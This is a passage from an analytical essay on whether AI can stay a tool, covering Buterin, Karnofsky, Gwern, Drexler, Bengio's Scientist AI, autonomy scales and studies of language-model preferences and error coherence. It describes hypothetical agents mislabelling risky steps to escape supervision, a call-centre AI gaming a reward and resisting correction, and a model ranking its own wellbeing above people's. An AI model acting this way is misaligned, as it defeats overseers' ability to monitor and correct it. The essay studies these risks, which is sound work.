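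Buterin's complaint about SB-1047 resembles the tenets' case against regulators, and the same objection applies to his soft pause. By regulating hardware he avoids betting on a particular kind of model, but someone would still have to recognise the critical moment. The three bodies would waste the pause, which lasts two years at most, if they acted too early, and it might fail if they acted too late.

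Verdon also worries about centralised power, and the subject came up again in his later interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. A supporter of his could point out that the soft pause lets any one of three bodies halt most of the world's AI hardware, and that a body could threaten to do so to get its way on an unrelated issue. Buterin's design limits this abuse, because a body that withheld its signature would also stop its own supporters' machines and so could not give anyone an advantage. Even so, this is a lot of power for an advocate of decentralisation to accept.

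Delay also has drawbacks, as Buterin has always said. Wiblin remarked in 2024 that a risk of between 1 and 10 per cent is almost the most inconvenient one to have, since it leaves unclear whether slowing down is worthwhile. For illustration, if four extra years cut the chance of extinction from 8 per cent to 7, they would save 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, 60 million more people would die over the four years of delay. Fairly small changes to these guesses would reverse the result, unless one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

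The points about steering, power and delay are serious objections to slowing AI down, but someone could accept all of them and still think that AI may become a rival to humanity and that nobody has a good remedy. Only the argument from continuity challenges the exception itself, and it will not reassure anyone who cares whether humans survive.

Buterin has also discussed a danger that would remain even if all AI stayed under its users' control. In a May 2026 interview, a16z's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, he talked about people relying too much on automated systems and the importance of continuing to think for themselves. After a few months of good letters, the property manager who insists on approving every one might start approving them unread. She would then no longer be deciding what her software sent, even though it still waited for her click.

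## Tools and agents, and whether AI can remain a tool

Buterin's advice to build "AI-as-tools" is useful only if people can tell a tool from an agent and have good reason to keep using tools. Here, a tool is something that does not choose goals or start anything without being asked. A tool can still be extremely clever, and it can even act on the world, as long as a person has chosen its purpose and started it. This definition fits some familiar software better than other software.

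| Software | What a person sets | What the software works out | Does it start anything unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map application | The destination | The route | Rarely, as when it offers a faster route mid-journey |
| Autopilot | The flight path | Constant small movements of the controls | No |
| Trading program | The aim, the markets and the limits on losses | What to buy and sell, and when | Every trade, under one standing instruction |
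| Coding assistant | A line to complete or a fault to repair | Anything from the next few words to changes across many files | It depends on how the programmer runs it |

The map application is clearly a tool. So is the autopilot, although it constantly moves the controls without anyone's approval. Acting without approval therefore does not by itself make something an agent, at least when the task is narrow and a person can take back the controls.

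The trading program is harder to classify because the answer depends on how broad its instruction is, not on the kind of software. If its owner tells it to buy a share whenever the price falls below $10, it does what a broker would do with the same instruction, only faster. If its owner tells it to make as much money as it can, it will select intermediate aims that nobody at the firm has thought of, such as building up a large holding in coffee. Saying that it selects no ends then sounds like a technicality.

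Like the model that booked the dental appointment, the coding assistant can be either a tool or an agent. A programmer who uses it to complete lines accepts or rejects each suggestion. If she runs it in a loop with permission to edit files, it may replace an outdated component that she didn't mention in her bug report. The difference between a tool and an agent is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the model itself.

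### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that hoped to build a safe superintelligent agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings. Karnofsky argues that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

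Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers, but it could just as well have listed its leading candidates with their scores. He thought that programmers could probably separate the two steps in a general AI too, and that people should expect such an AI to work as a tool by default.

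He also distinguished his proposal from an "oracle", which he took to mean an AI that has its own goals and that people confine and question. A tool would have no goals to restrain, but it could still gain some freedom over time. If it needed more data, it would produce a request listing the data and the reasons for it, and people could stop reviewing a type of request once experience showed that such requests were safe. This is sensible, but a series of such reasonable changes could gradually turn a tool into an agent.

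A more basic difficulty is that once a program can work out an excellent plan, a programmer needs only an afternoon to make it execute the plan instead of displaying it. One of Karnofsky's readers joked about a program that calculates how to bring about peace on earth and then asks the user to press Enter. A user who cannot follow the plan is not directing anything by pressing the key.

Karnofsky had considered that developers might release agents to get ahead of rivals. He replied that people that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to develop such a theory, but it implies that building tools does not protect anyone from people who build agents.

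### Whether the most capable systems must be agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied that agents would outcompete tools economically and also learn better. The claim about learning is more surprising, since it implies that the best tool would be less intelligent than the best agent as well as slower to use.

Gwern's reason is that a system learns more if it can affect what it learns from. Suppose engineers want a robot arm to grip a cup. Gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements, so a record of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, and a system that only studied the record would learn very little. It would improve if it could try its best guess, see the result and try again. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, and became superhuman only by playing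 against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions.

The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so it doesn't show which kind engineers can build more cheaply or safely. Many of his examples of action are also mild, such as selecting which photograph to study next or spending longer on a difficult part of an image. A program that did those things would still be a tool by ordinary standards. Even AlphaGo acted only within games of Go, and its owners could have used the finished program just to suggest moves to a human player. A system that needs to act while it learns may still serve as a tool afterwards.

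But *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers cannot make them docile just by wanting to. If this is right, removing the execution step would not produce Karnofsky's tool, because the tendency to steer towards results that the system acquired in training could still affect what it displayed. A large neural network may also have no separate scoring step for a programmer to isolate.

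Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether very general ability has to belong to a single system. He described AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new ones. A translation service could surpass every human translator and know a great deal about the world without having any aim beyond translating the text. For a project as broad as curing cancer, Drexler expected some systems to model cells, others to plan experiments and others to compare proposals. People would approve clinical trials because the law requires it and because oversight is part of the job. No system would have the whole aim of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to kidnap test subjects, as some people fear a single agent given the entire job might do.

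Developers have since built general models that translate, write software and do much else, so AI has not specialised quite as Drexler described. His idea of bounded tasks has held up better, because a company can give a general model a narrow job and few permissions. He admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might behave like an agent nobody intended to build. For example, if a shop connected separate programs for setting prices, ordering stock and writing advertisements, together they might pursue sales in ways that none of them would alone.

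### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to design a system that would remain a tool however capable it became. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. It outputs probabilities and explanations and takes no other action.

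They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. Removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. They define a goal as an arbitrary preference for one outcome over another. A program trained only to label photographs accurately has no such preference, but it would have a slight one if its developers counted mistakes about cats double.

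Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. If an AI announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewarded the AI for accurate predictions would then favour self-fulfilling ones, and the AI might learn to influence events without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen in an imagined world where its answer had no effect.

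*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, adds a requirement called consequence-invariant training. The training process may score the predictor only against a fixed body of data, never against the effects of its own answers. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their performance after release. They must also separate claims from facts in the training data. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data records the announcement as a claim, and the predictor must use all the evidence to estimate whether the product is safe.

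Goals might emerge by accident, even though the training never rewards them. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, summarises its reply to this objection in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and the training does not encourage this. The paper concludes that, under certain conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small. This is reassuring only if a real model meets those conditions, and LawZero is still developing one. In September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million to the project and Germany committed €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

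Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could still turn a perfect predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out each answer, and feeding the results back in. Karnofsky's proposal has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the predictor to check questions and answers for danger, and they add that technical measures alone will not be enough.

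They expect people to build agents anyway, so they also offer Scientist AI as a guard that supervises agents instead of replacing them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance that the patch causes harm, and the surrounding software would block it if the chance exceeded a limit people had set. The limit would have to be very low for long tasks. If every step carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of harm, a task of 1,000 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

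### The cost of approval

The economic argument for agents does not depend on how anyone trains them. It has four premises:

1. An AI system can do many tasks acceptably without a person approving each step.
2. Approval takes time and attention, and it accounts for more of the total cost as AI becomes faster and cheaper.
3. People who stop approving each step therefore get more done than people who continue.
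4. Competition rewards the people who stop, so others have to follow or fall behind.

If all four are true of some kind of work, agents will tend to replace tools there, even if everyone involved would prefer tools.

Arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one. Approval alone takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the AI needs two seconds per step, its own work takes about 33 minutes. An AI twice as fast would save only 17 minutes, while dropping approval would save more than eight hours. Most people would either stop requiring approval or start to approve steps without reading them.

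Gwern makes this point using Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the software can make the firm more than twice as fast. He adds that slow human reactions also make accidents worse. At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, faulty software caused huge losses in 2012 before people could find the fault and stop it.

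The first premise becomes true of more tasks as AI improves, and human checks may become less useful. Gwern compares overseers to drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the skill to correct it. He also doubts that airline pilots make flights safer overall, since human error causes most accidents. That evidence is weak, because accident records include pilots' mistakes but not the flights on which a pilot corrected the autopilot. Military drones are a better example. He reports that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that the workload was turning those it had into rubber stamps.

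*Tools want to become agents* observes that an AI is one of the resources available to whoever controls it, so the best plan a tool AI can recommend may involve using it as an agent. If a warehouse manager asks for the cheapest way to run the night shift, the accurate answer could be to let the AI run it. The AI would not need any ambition to give that answer, since it would only be answering the manager's question.

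The fourth premise is true of only some decisions. Drexler accepts it for missile guidance and financial trading, where a slow decision may be worthless. He rejects it for strategy, arguing that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, and that people would usually have time to choose between them. People can also take their time deciding in advance how to respond quickly, as when the United States spends years planning how it would answer a nuclear attack within minutes.

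This is convincing for a choice that takes weeks, though people would depend heavily on the list of options. Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary might leave out the drawback people would care about. Small decisions also add up. Software that approves every loan at a bank largely settles the bank's lending strategy, whatever the directors vote for.

### Supervision without approving every step

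Instead of approving every step or none, users could check a random sample. Checking 50 of the 1,000 steps would take 25 minutes, and if 20 steps were faulty, the chance of finding at least one would be a little under two in three. This works quite well for repeated mistakes, because a user who finds one will know to look for others. But a single disastrous step would have only a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, and the money might have left the account before anyone checked it.

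Requiring approval only for risky steps is usually better. The software could pause before it makes a payment, deletes a file or writes to a stranger. If ten of the 1,000 steps were risky, a person could think about each for five minutes and finish in 50 minutes. They would probably judge those ten steps better than if they had to review all 1,000 in a row.

It is hard to know which steps are risky. A fixed list will miss harm that comes from several steps that each look harmless, such as small permission changes that together make a private folder public. If the agent labels its own steps, it can avoid supervision by mislabelling one. A separate predictor like Scientist AI could judge which steps are risky, and this may be its most valuable use.

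How much supervision is worthwhile depends on what errors cost. At $40 an hour, approving all 1,000 steps costs about $333. If approval removes a 1 in 100 chance of a $10,000 mistake, it saves $100 on average and isn't worth the money. If the mistake would cost $100,000, approval saves $1,000 on average, and a careful user will keep it. People will therefore probably keep supervising agents that move large sums or treat patients long after they stop watching agents that sort photographs. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

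If someone else would bear the $100,000 loss, the user has reason to be that careful only under liability rules like those Buterin proposes. In *d/acc*, Buterin also suggests a sort of tax on control, under which companies that keep control of what they build must use some of that control, perhaps 20 per cent, for public purposes. This might require the company running an agent to block dangerous actions. However, a developer could avoid the tax by publishing its model and giving up control. Anyone could then run the model as an unsupervised agent.

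### One developer and a whole society

A single developer can decide to build only tools, and for some this will be a stable choice. Doctors and lawyers may prefer software that leaves decisions to them, since they answer for the results. Public money can support a laboratory, such as LawZero, that doesn't sell agents. But the developer controls only its own product. If it publishes the model or lets customers connect it to their own software, somebody can add the loop that turns it into an agent.

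A society cannot rely on developers to choose to build only tools. If 99 out of 100 did, the last one could still sell agents to everyone who wanted them. Buterin objects that slowing technology lets whoever cheats get ahead, so the same objection applies to his own advice wherever agents offer a large advantage.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope good tools would make an agreement easier, because countries would lose less by giving up dangerous agents. This is plausible in science, where a predictor that proposed and assessed hypotheses might provide much of the benefit of an agent. It is less plausible in war, where a country that secretly kept its agents could react faster than one that gave them up.

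Instead of keeping every AI system a tool, a society can let agents do routine work and require a person to make particular decisions. Many countries already require a pilot in an airliner's cockpit and a qualified person's signature on a prescription, although software could do much of both jobs. These rules last because inspectors can find out who broke them. Similar rules would be much harder to enforce against someone running an agent on private computers.

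Buterin's advice is therefore sound for developers but a weak safeguard for everyone else. With better tools, people lose less by staying in charge, and the tools may also help them supervise agents. But where agents are much faster, people will keep using tools only if liability or another rule makes it worthwhile.

The economic pressure also supports the AI exception less than it might seem to. It favours systems that need less supervision, not necessarily systems with goals of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets also reward keeping AI under control. A haulage firm gains from an agent that books lorries without asking, but not from one that decides where to send them based on its own goals.

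## Three meanings of agency: autonomy, goal-directedness and independent interests

People may call something an agent because it works without supervision, because it steers towards an outcome, or because it has interests of its own. Animals usually have all three properties, so the properties are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. A factory robot may weld car doors unsupervised all night, although it only repeats fixed movements. A chess engine used for analysis steers strongly towards winning, but it does nothing until the player enters a position, and the player decides whether to make the move it suggests. A dog under anaesthetic cannot act or pursue anything, but it still has interests, because the operation can go well or badly for it.

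Arguments about AI often conflate these properties. Buterin, for example, contrasts tools with both autonomous agents and a new form of life, but a system could run for years without supervision and be nothing like a living thing. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, says there is no agreed definition of an AI agent.

### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They imagine asking an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT. The model, the tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes:

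1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request. It might suggest search terms or summarise a report that the user has opened.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise, such as which research to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
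4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important step. It might ask for a password, or for a yes or no to a report format it has already selected.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving cars.

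An agent's level of autonomy is separate from its ability. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day, working through thousands of sums unsupervised. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps checking with its user is much less autonomous, though it could do far more damage.

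Other scales include ability in their definition of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one that reserves full autonomy for a system able to perform all tasks without oversight, and it reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. By Feng and colleagues' definition, a programmer could make a fully autonomous agent by removing the user's controls, however badly it performed. A claim that AI is or isn't yet autonomous therefore means little without a stated scale.

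The levels that Feng and colleagues define still depend partly on ability. To find an agent's level, they propose running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement in stages until it succeeds often enough. This comes close to measuring how much help the agent needs, which depends on its ability. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent could sit at a low level, with its user approving every step, while no person supervised the work. Anyone relying on these levels to keep people in control would have to check whether the user is a person.

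Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use a broader idea of agency, with four marks that each come in degrees:

- **Underspecification:** the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
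- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, selects the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only to be given the subject. Autonomy corresponds mainly to directness of impact, and they separate it from agency because of cases like a factory robot, which works alone but affects only the product in front of it. They also argue that calling a system an agent does not excuse the people behind it, just as an employer can be liable for harm done by an employee it was negligent in hiring.

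### Goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps them predict what it will do, even if they haven't determined what goes on inside it. He called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". Someone could in principle predict a chess engine's next move by tracing billions of operations on a computer chip, but it is far easier to assume that the engine is trying to win and look for a strong move. By contrast, assuming that a falling stone is trying to reach the ground adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

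However, something can produce a result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any device could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. The paper counts a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

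They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75 per cent chance of ending up on the side it chooses and a 25 per cent chance of slipping to the other. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, its chance is 30 per cent.

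Now suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time, and they give it enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gives the 70 per cent chance. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left, while a mouse with a habit of choosing right will keep choosing right. Before the change, nobody could have told the two apart by watching them.

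A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to AI systems that learn by reinforcement. Training would produce a different system if actions had different effects, but the finished system generally would not adapt, because training has stopped. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

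Agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their training has usually stopped too, but they can read about changes in their situation. If the agent that booked the dental appointment read that every reservation now cost $50, it might check the calendar more carefully before reserving. It would then pass the test for changes it could read about and understand, but perhaps fail it for others.

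MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take a possible goal and model how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, assuming its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

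Their simplest case is another mouse, which sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives an 80 per cent chance to moving towards the cheese and 20 per cent to moving away. To judge a prediction, they average the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

- Assuming the mouse seeks cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
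- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

For a single choice between two options, scores range from zero for a mouse that moves at random to 0.69 for one that always finds the cheese. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets little more than a quarter of the maximum, because a random mouse would find it half the time. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since it would be just as predictable. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each extra decision is another test of whether the goal predicts behaviour.

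The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by luck. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a windy grid to a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though the agent still behaved as well as possible, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The main difficulty is knowing which goal to test. A mouse that always turns left scores zero for seeking cheese but 0.69 for seeking the left-hand square. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any fully predictable system gets the maximum score if its goal is defined as doing whatever it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from such problems that nobody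 can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model.

This conclusion is probably right for the general question of how goal-directed a system is, but it matters less when someone suspects a particular goal. If a bank suspects its lending software of steering loans towards one builder, it can test whether that goal predicts the software's decisions better than chance. The bank chooses which goal to test, but the result depends on the software's decisions. A low score would rule out only the goals the bank had thought of.

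### Whether language models have stable goals

A system could steer towards an outcome during one task and have no goal that lasted beyond it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for more stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. They presented the pairs in both orders and, for most experiments, repeated each question ten times.

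They then looked for cycles, in which a model picks a parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a holiday, and the holiday over the parrot. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. For the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to fit all of a model's answers to a single scale. On this scale, each event x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of picking x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ uses the bell curve to convert the number in brackets into a probability. For example, if two events have average values of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the more valuable one 84 per cent of the time. Such scales predicted the answers of larger models more accurately.

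The scale also had some success with other kinds of question. When asked in an open-ended question which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest value more than 60 per cent of the time. In 20 short scenarios, the larger models' answers gave more value to situations likely to lead to good results, as if these were means to an end. The evidence of goals would be stronger if the models also changed their rankings when told, for example, that hard work had begun to harm people's chances of promotion.

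Critics pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which event had that label. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they show that averaging the answers from both orders makes the scale fit much better. Their interpretation is plausible, but averaging would also improve the fit if the bias were just noise.

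More fundamentally, consistent answers need not come from a goal. A program that always picked whichever description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Critics also suspected that the questions measured a default character that a model adopts when nobody tells it to be anyone else. The study found that the rankings were stable for a given character, but that a short instruction could replace the character. Rankings stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or placed them after long passages about software. But when they told a model to answer as various politicians, the rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

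Some of the rankings also conflict with models' direct answers. GPT-4o's answers implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the same model may deny valuing one nationality over another when asked outright. If a person's answers conflicted in this way, we would look at what they did. Yamin, Tang and colleagues move in this direction in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which gives models decisions to make under uncertainty. They ask a model how likely the possible facts are and what it would decide, then calculate how bad each outcome would have to be for that decision to make sense. This is closer to observing behaviour, although answering a question about a decision is still different from carrying it out.

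*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looks at mistakes instead of preferences. A model pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, while the mistakes of a model with no stable goal should vary. The paper splits a model's error into squared bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that differs between attempts. It calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero, and a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores one.

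Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones had more scattered errors, though they were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

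*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one. In a made-up example, an old model has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, so its total error is 0.4 and its incoherence is 50 per cent. A new model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, so its total error is only 0.05, but its incoherence is 80 per cent. The new model is far more reliable, and most people would call it more coherent.

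The result about long reasoning might also come from the questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then have more scattered errors whichever model was answering. In comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence. They stood by their main finding that errors do not reliably become more systematic as models improve.

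Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and they did not think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing. If developers did reward the wrong thing, the researchers would expect systematic errors to dominate as models became more capable. People fear this situation most, so the study offers limited reassurance about it.

The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that language models can give very consistent answers about what they prefer and still make inconsistent mistakes on hard tasks. Neither study tested whether a model kept pursuing the same goal across a series of separate tasks. Both used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to newer agents that work for much longer.

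### Independent interests

An AI system's "interests" could be any of three things, with very different consequences: ends somebody assigned to it, ends it acquired in training, or a welfare of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.

An agent's assigned ends belong to whoever assigned them. If a criminal tells an agent to trick pensioners out of their savings, the agent works against the pensioners, but the conflict is between them and the criminal, and it ends if the criminal gives the agent a different instruction. An acquired end can set a system against the people who built or use it, and a new instruction may not remove that end.

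Suppose a phone company trains an AI system to answer customers' calls and rewards it for keeping them short. The company wants the system to solve problems quickly, but the system learns to cut off anyone whose problem is difficult. This might be only a habit. The company could test this by counting repeat calls as part of the original call, so that cutting people off would make the recorded call longer. If the system learned of the change and began to solve the difficult problems, it was pursuing short calls as a goal. It would be harder to correct than a system with a bad habit, because it might find another way to get rid of callers if the company disabled its ability to hang up.

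The system in this example doesn't have to be conscious to conflict with customers. It only has to steer towards something other than the help they want. Chan and colleagues likewise set consciousness aside when they discuss the harms of agentic systems. A being can also have a welfare without any conflict, as a contented pet does. If an AI system had a welfare, people would have to ask how they ought to treat it, but that alone would not be a reason to fear it.

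Goal-directedness is easy to confuse with having independent interests when a model describes itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and they described this as a degree of selfishness. The answers do not show that GPT-4o has any wellbeing, since a model can learn to write about its wellbeing from people who have written about theirs. But if an agent acted on such a ranking, people could lose out even if the agent had no wellbeing to improve.

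Acquired preferences aren't necessarily permanent. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the effect carried over to situations outside the training data. This is encouraging, but developers can correct a preference this way only if they have noticed it.

The table below applies the three meanings to six familiar things. In the last column, an end counts as independent only if nobody assigned it.

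| | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Independent interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High: it runs for years without help | Low: it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room | None: its owner sets the temperature |
| Chess engine | Low: it calculates when someone asks | High, but only within chess | None: its programmers gave it the aim of winning |
| Computer worm | High: it spreads without help, and its author may be unable to stop it | Usually low: it repeats a fixed routine | None: it carries out its author's plan, or a mistake in it |
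| Company | High: it acts without asking its shareholders about each decision | High: it changes its prices and products when the market changes | Some: it can drift from its founders' aims, but it has no welfare apart from that of the people in it |
| Dog | Moderate: it acts by itself within limits that its owner sets | High: it will try another way round a closed gate | Yes: it has ends that nobody assigned, and a welfare |
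| Coding agent | Low to high, depending on the settings | Moderate to high within a task, with little evidence of goals that last beyond it | Uncertain: it may have acquired ends in training, and there is no good evidence that it has a welfare |

Some of these scores depend on the definition. In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an earlier essay that inspired Hägele and colleagues' study, one commenter observed that a thermostat is extremely coherent by the essay's definition, since everything it does serves one simple purpose. It scores low on the causal test because it cannot adapt. The chess engine does well on the causal test only if programmers change the rules in its software. It would then look for different moves, but it could not detect that two players had agreed on new rules between themselves.

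Companies are the hardest case for the view that autonomy or goal-directedness alone makes AI exceptional. They have acted without constant supervision and pursued goals for centuries, sometimes against their founders' wishes. But they act through employees, who can refuse, resign or report what they have seen. An AI system that had acquired its own ends would not need employees in the same way, and might be more capable than any of them.

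Autonomy is the easiest of the coding agent's scores to establish and change, because it depends on the settings. The settings don't show what goals a model acquired in training. Reverse-engineering neural networks might one day reveal those goals, but MacDermott and colleagues describe this work as still in its infancy. For now, a user who wants to know whether a coding agent is trying to repair the software or only to pass the tests has to create a situation in which it can't do both.

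## Whether AI would have interests that compete with ours

An AI system could develop goals of its own in training without competing with people. A translation program that came to favour short words, for example, would translate slightly worse but endanger no one. For AI to compete with humanity, as Buterin fears it could, its goals would also have to conflict with what people need.

Some researchers expect AI systems to have interests that compete with ours because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Others expect it because competition will favour AI systems that gain influence, whatever their designers intended. A more recent argument is that people could gradually lose control to AI systems that follow every instruction, even if those systems have no goals of their own.

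### Survival and resources as means

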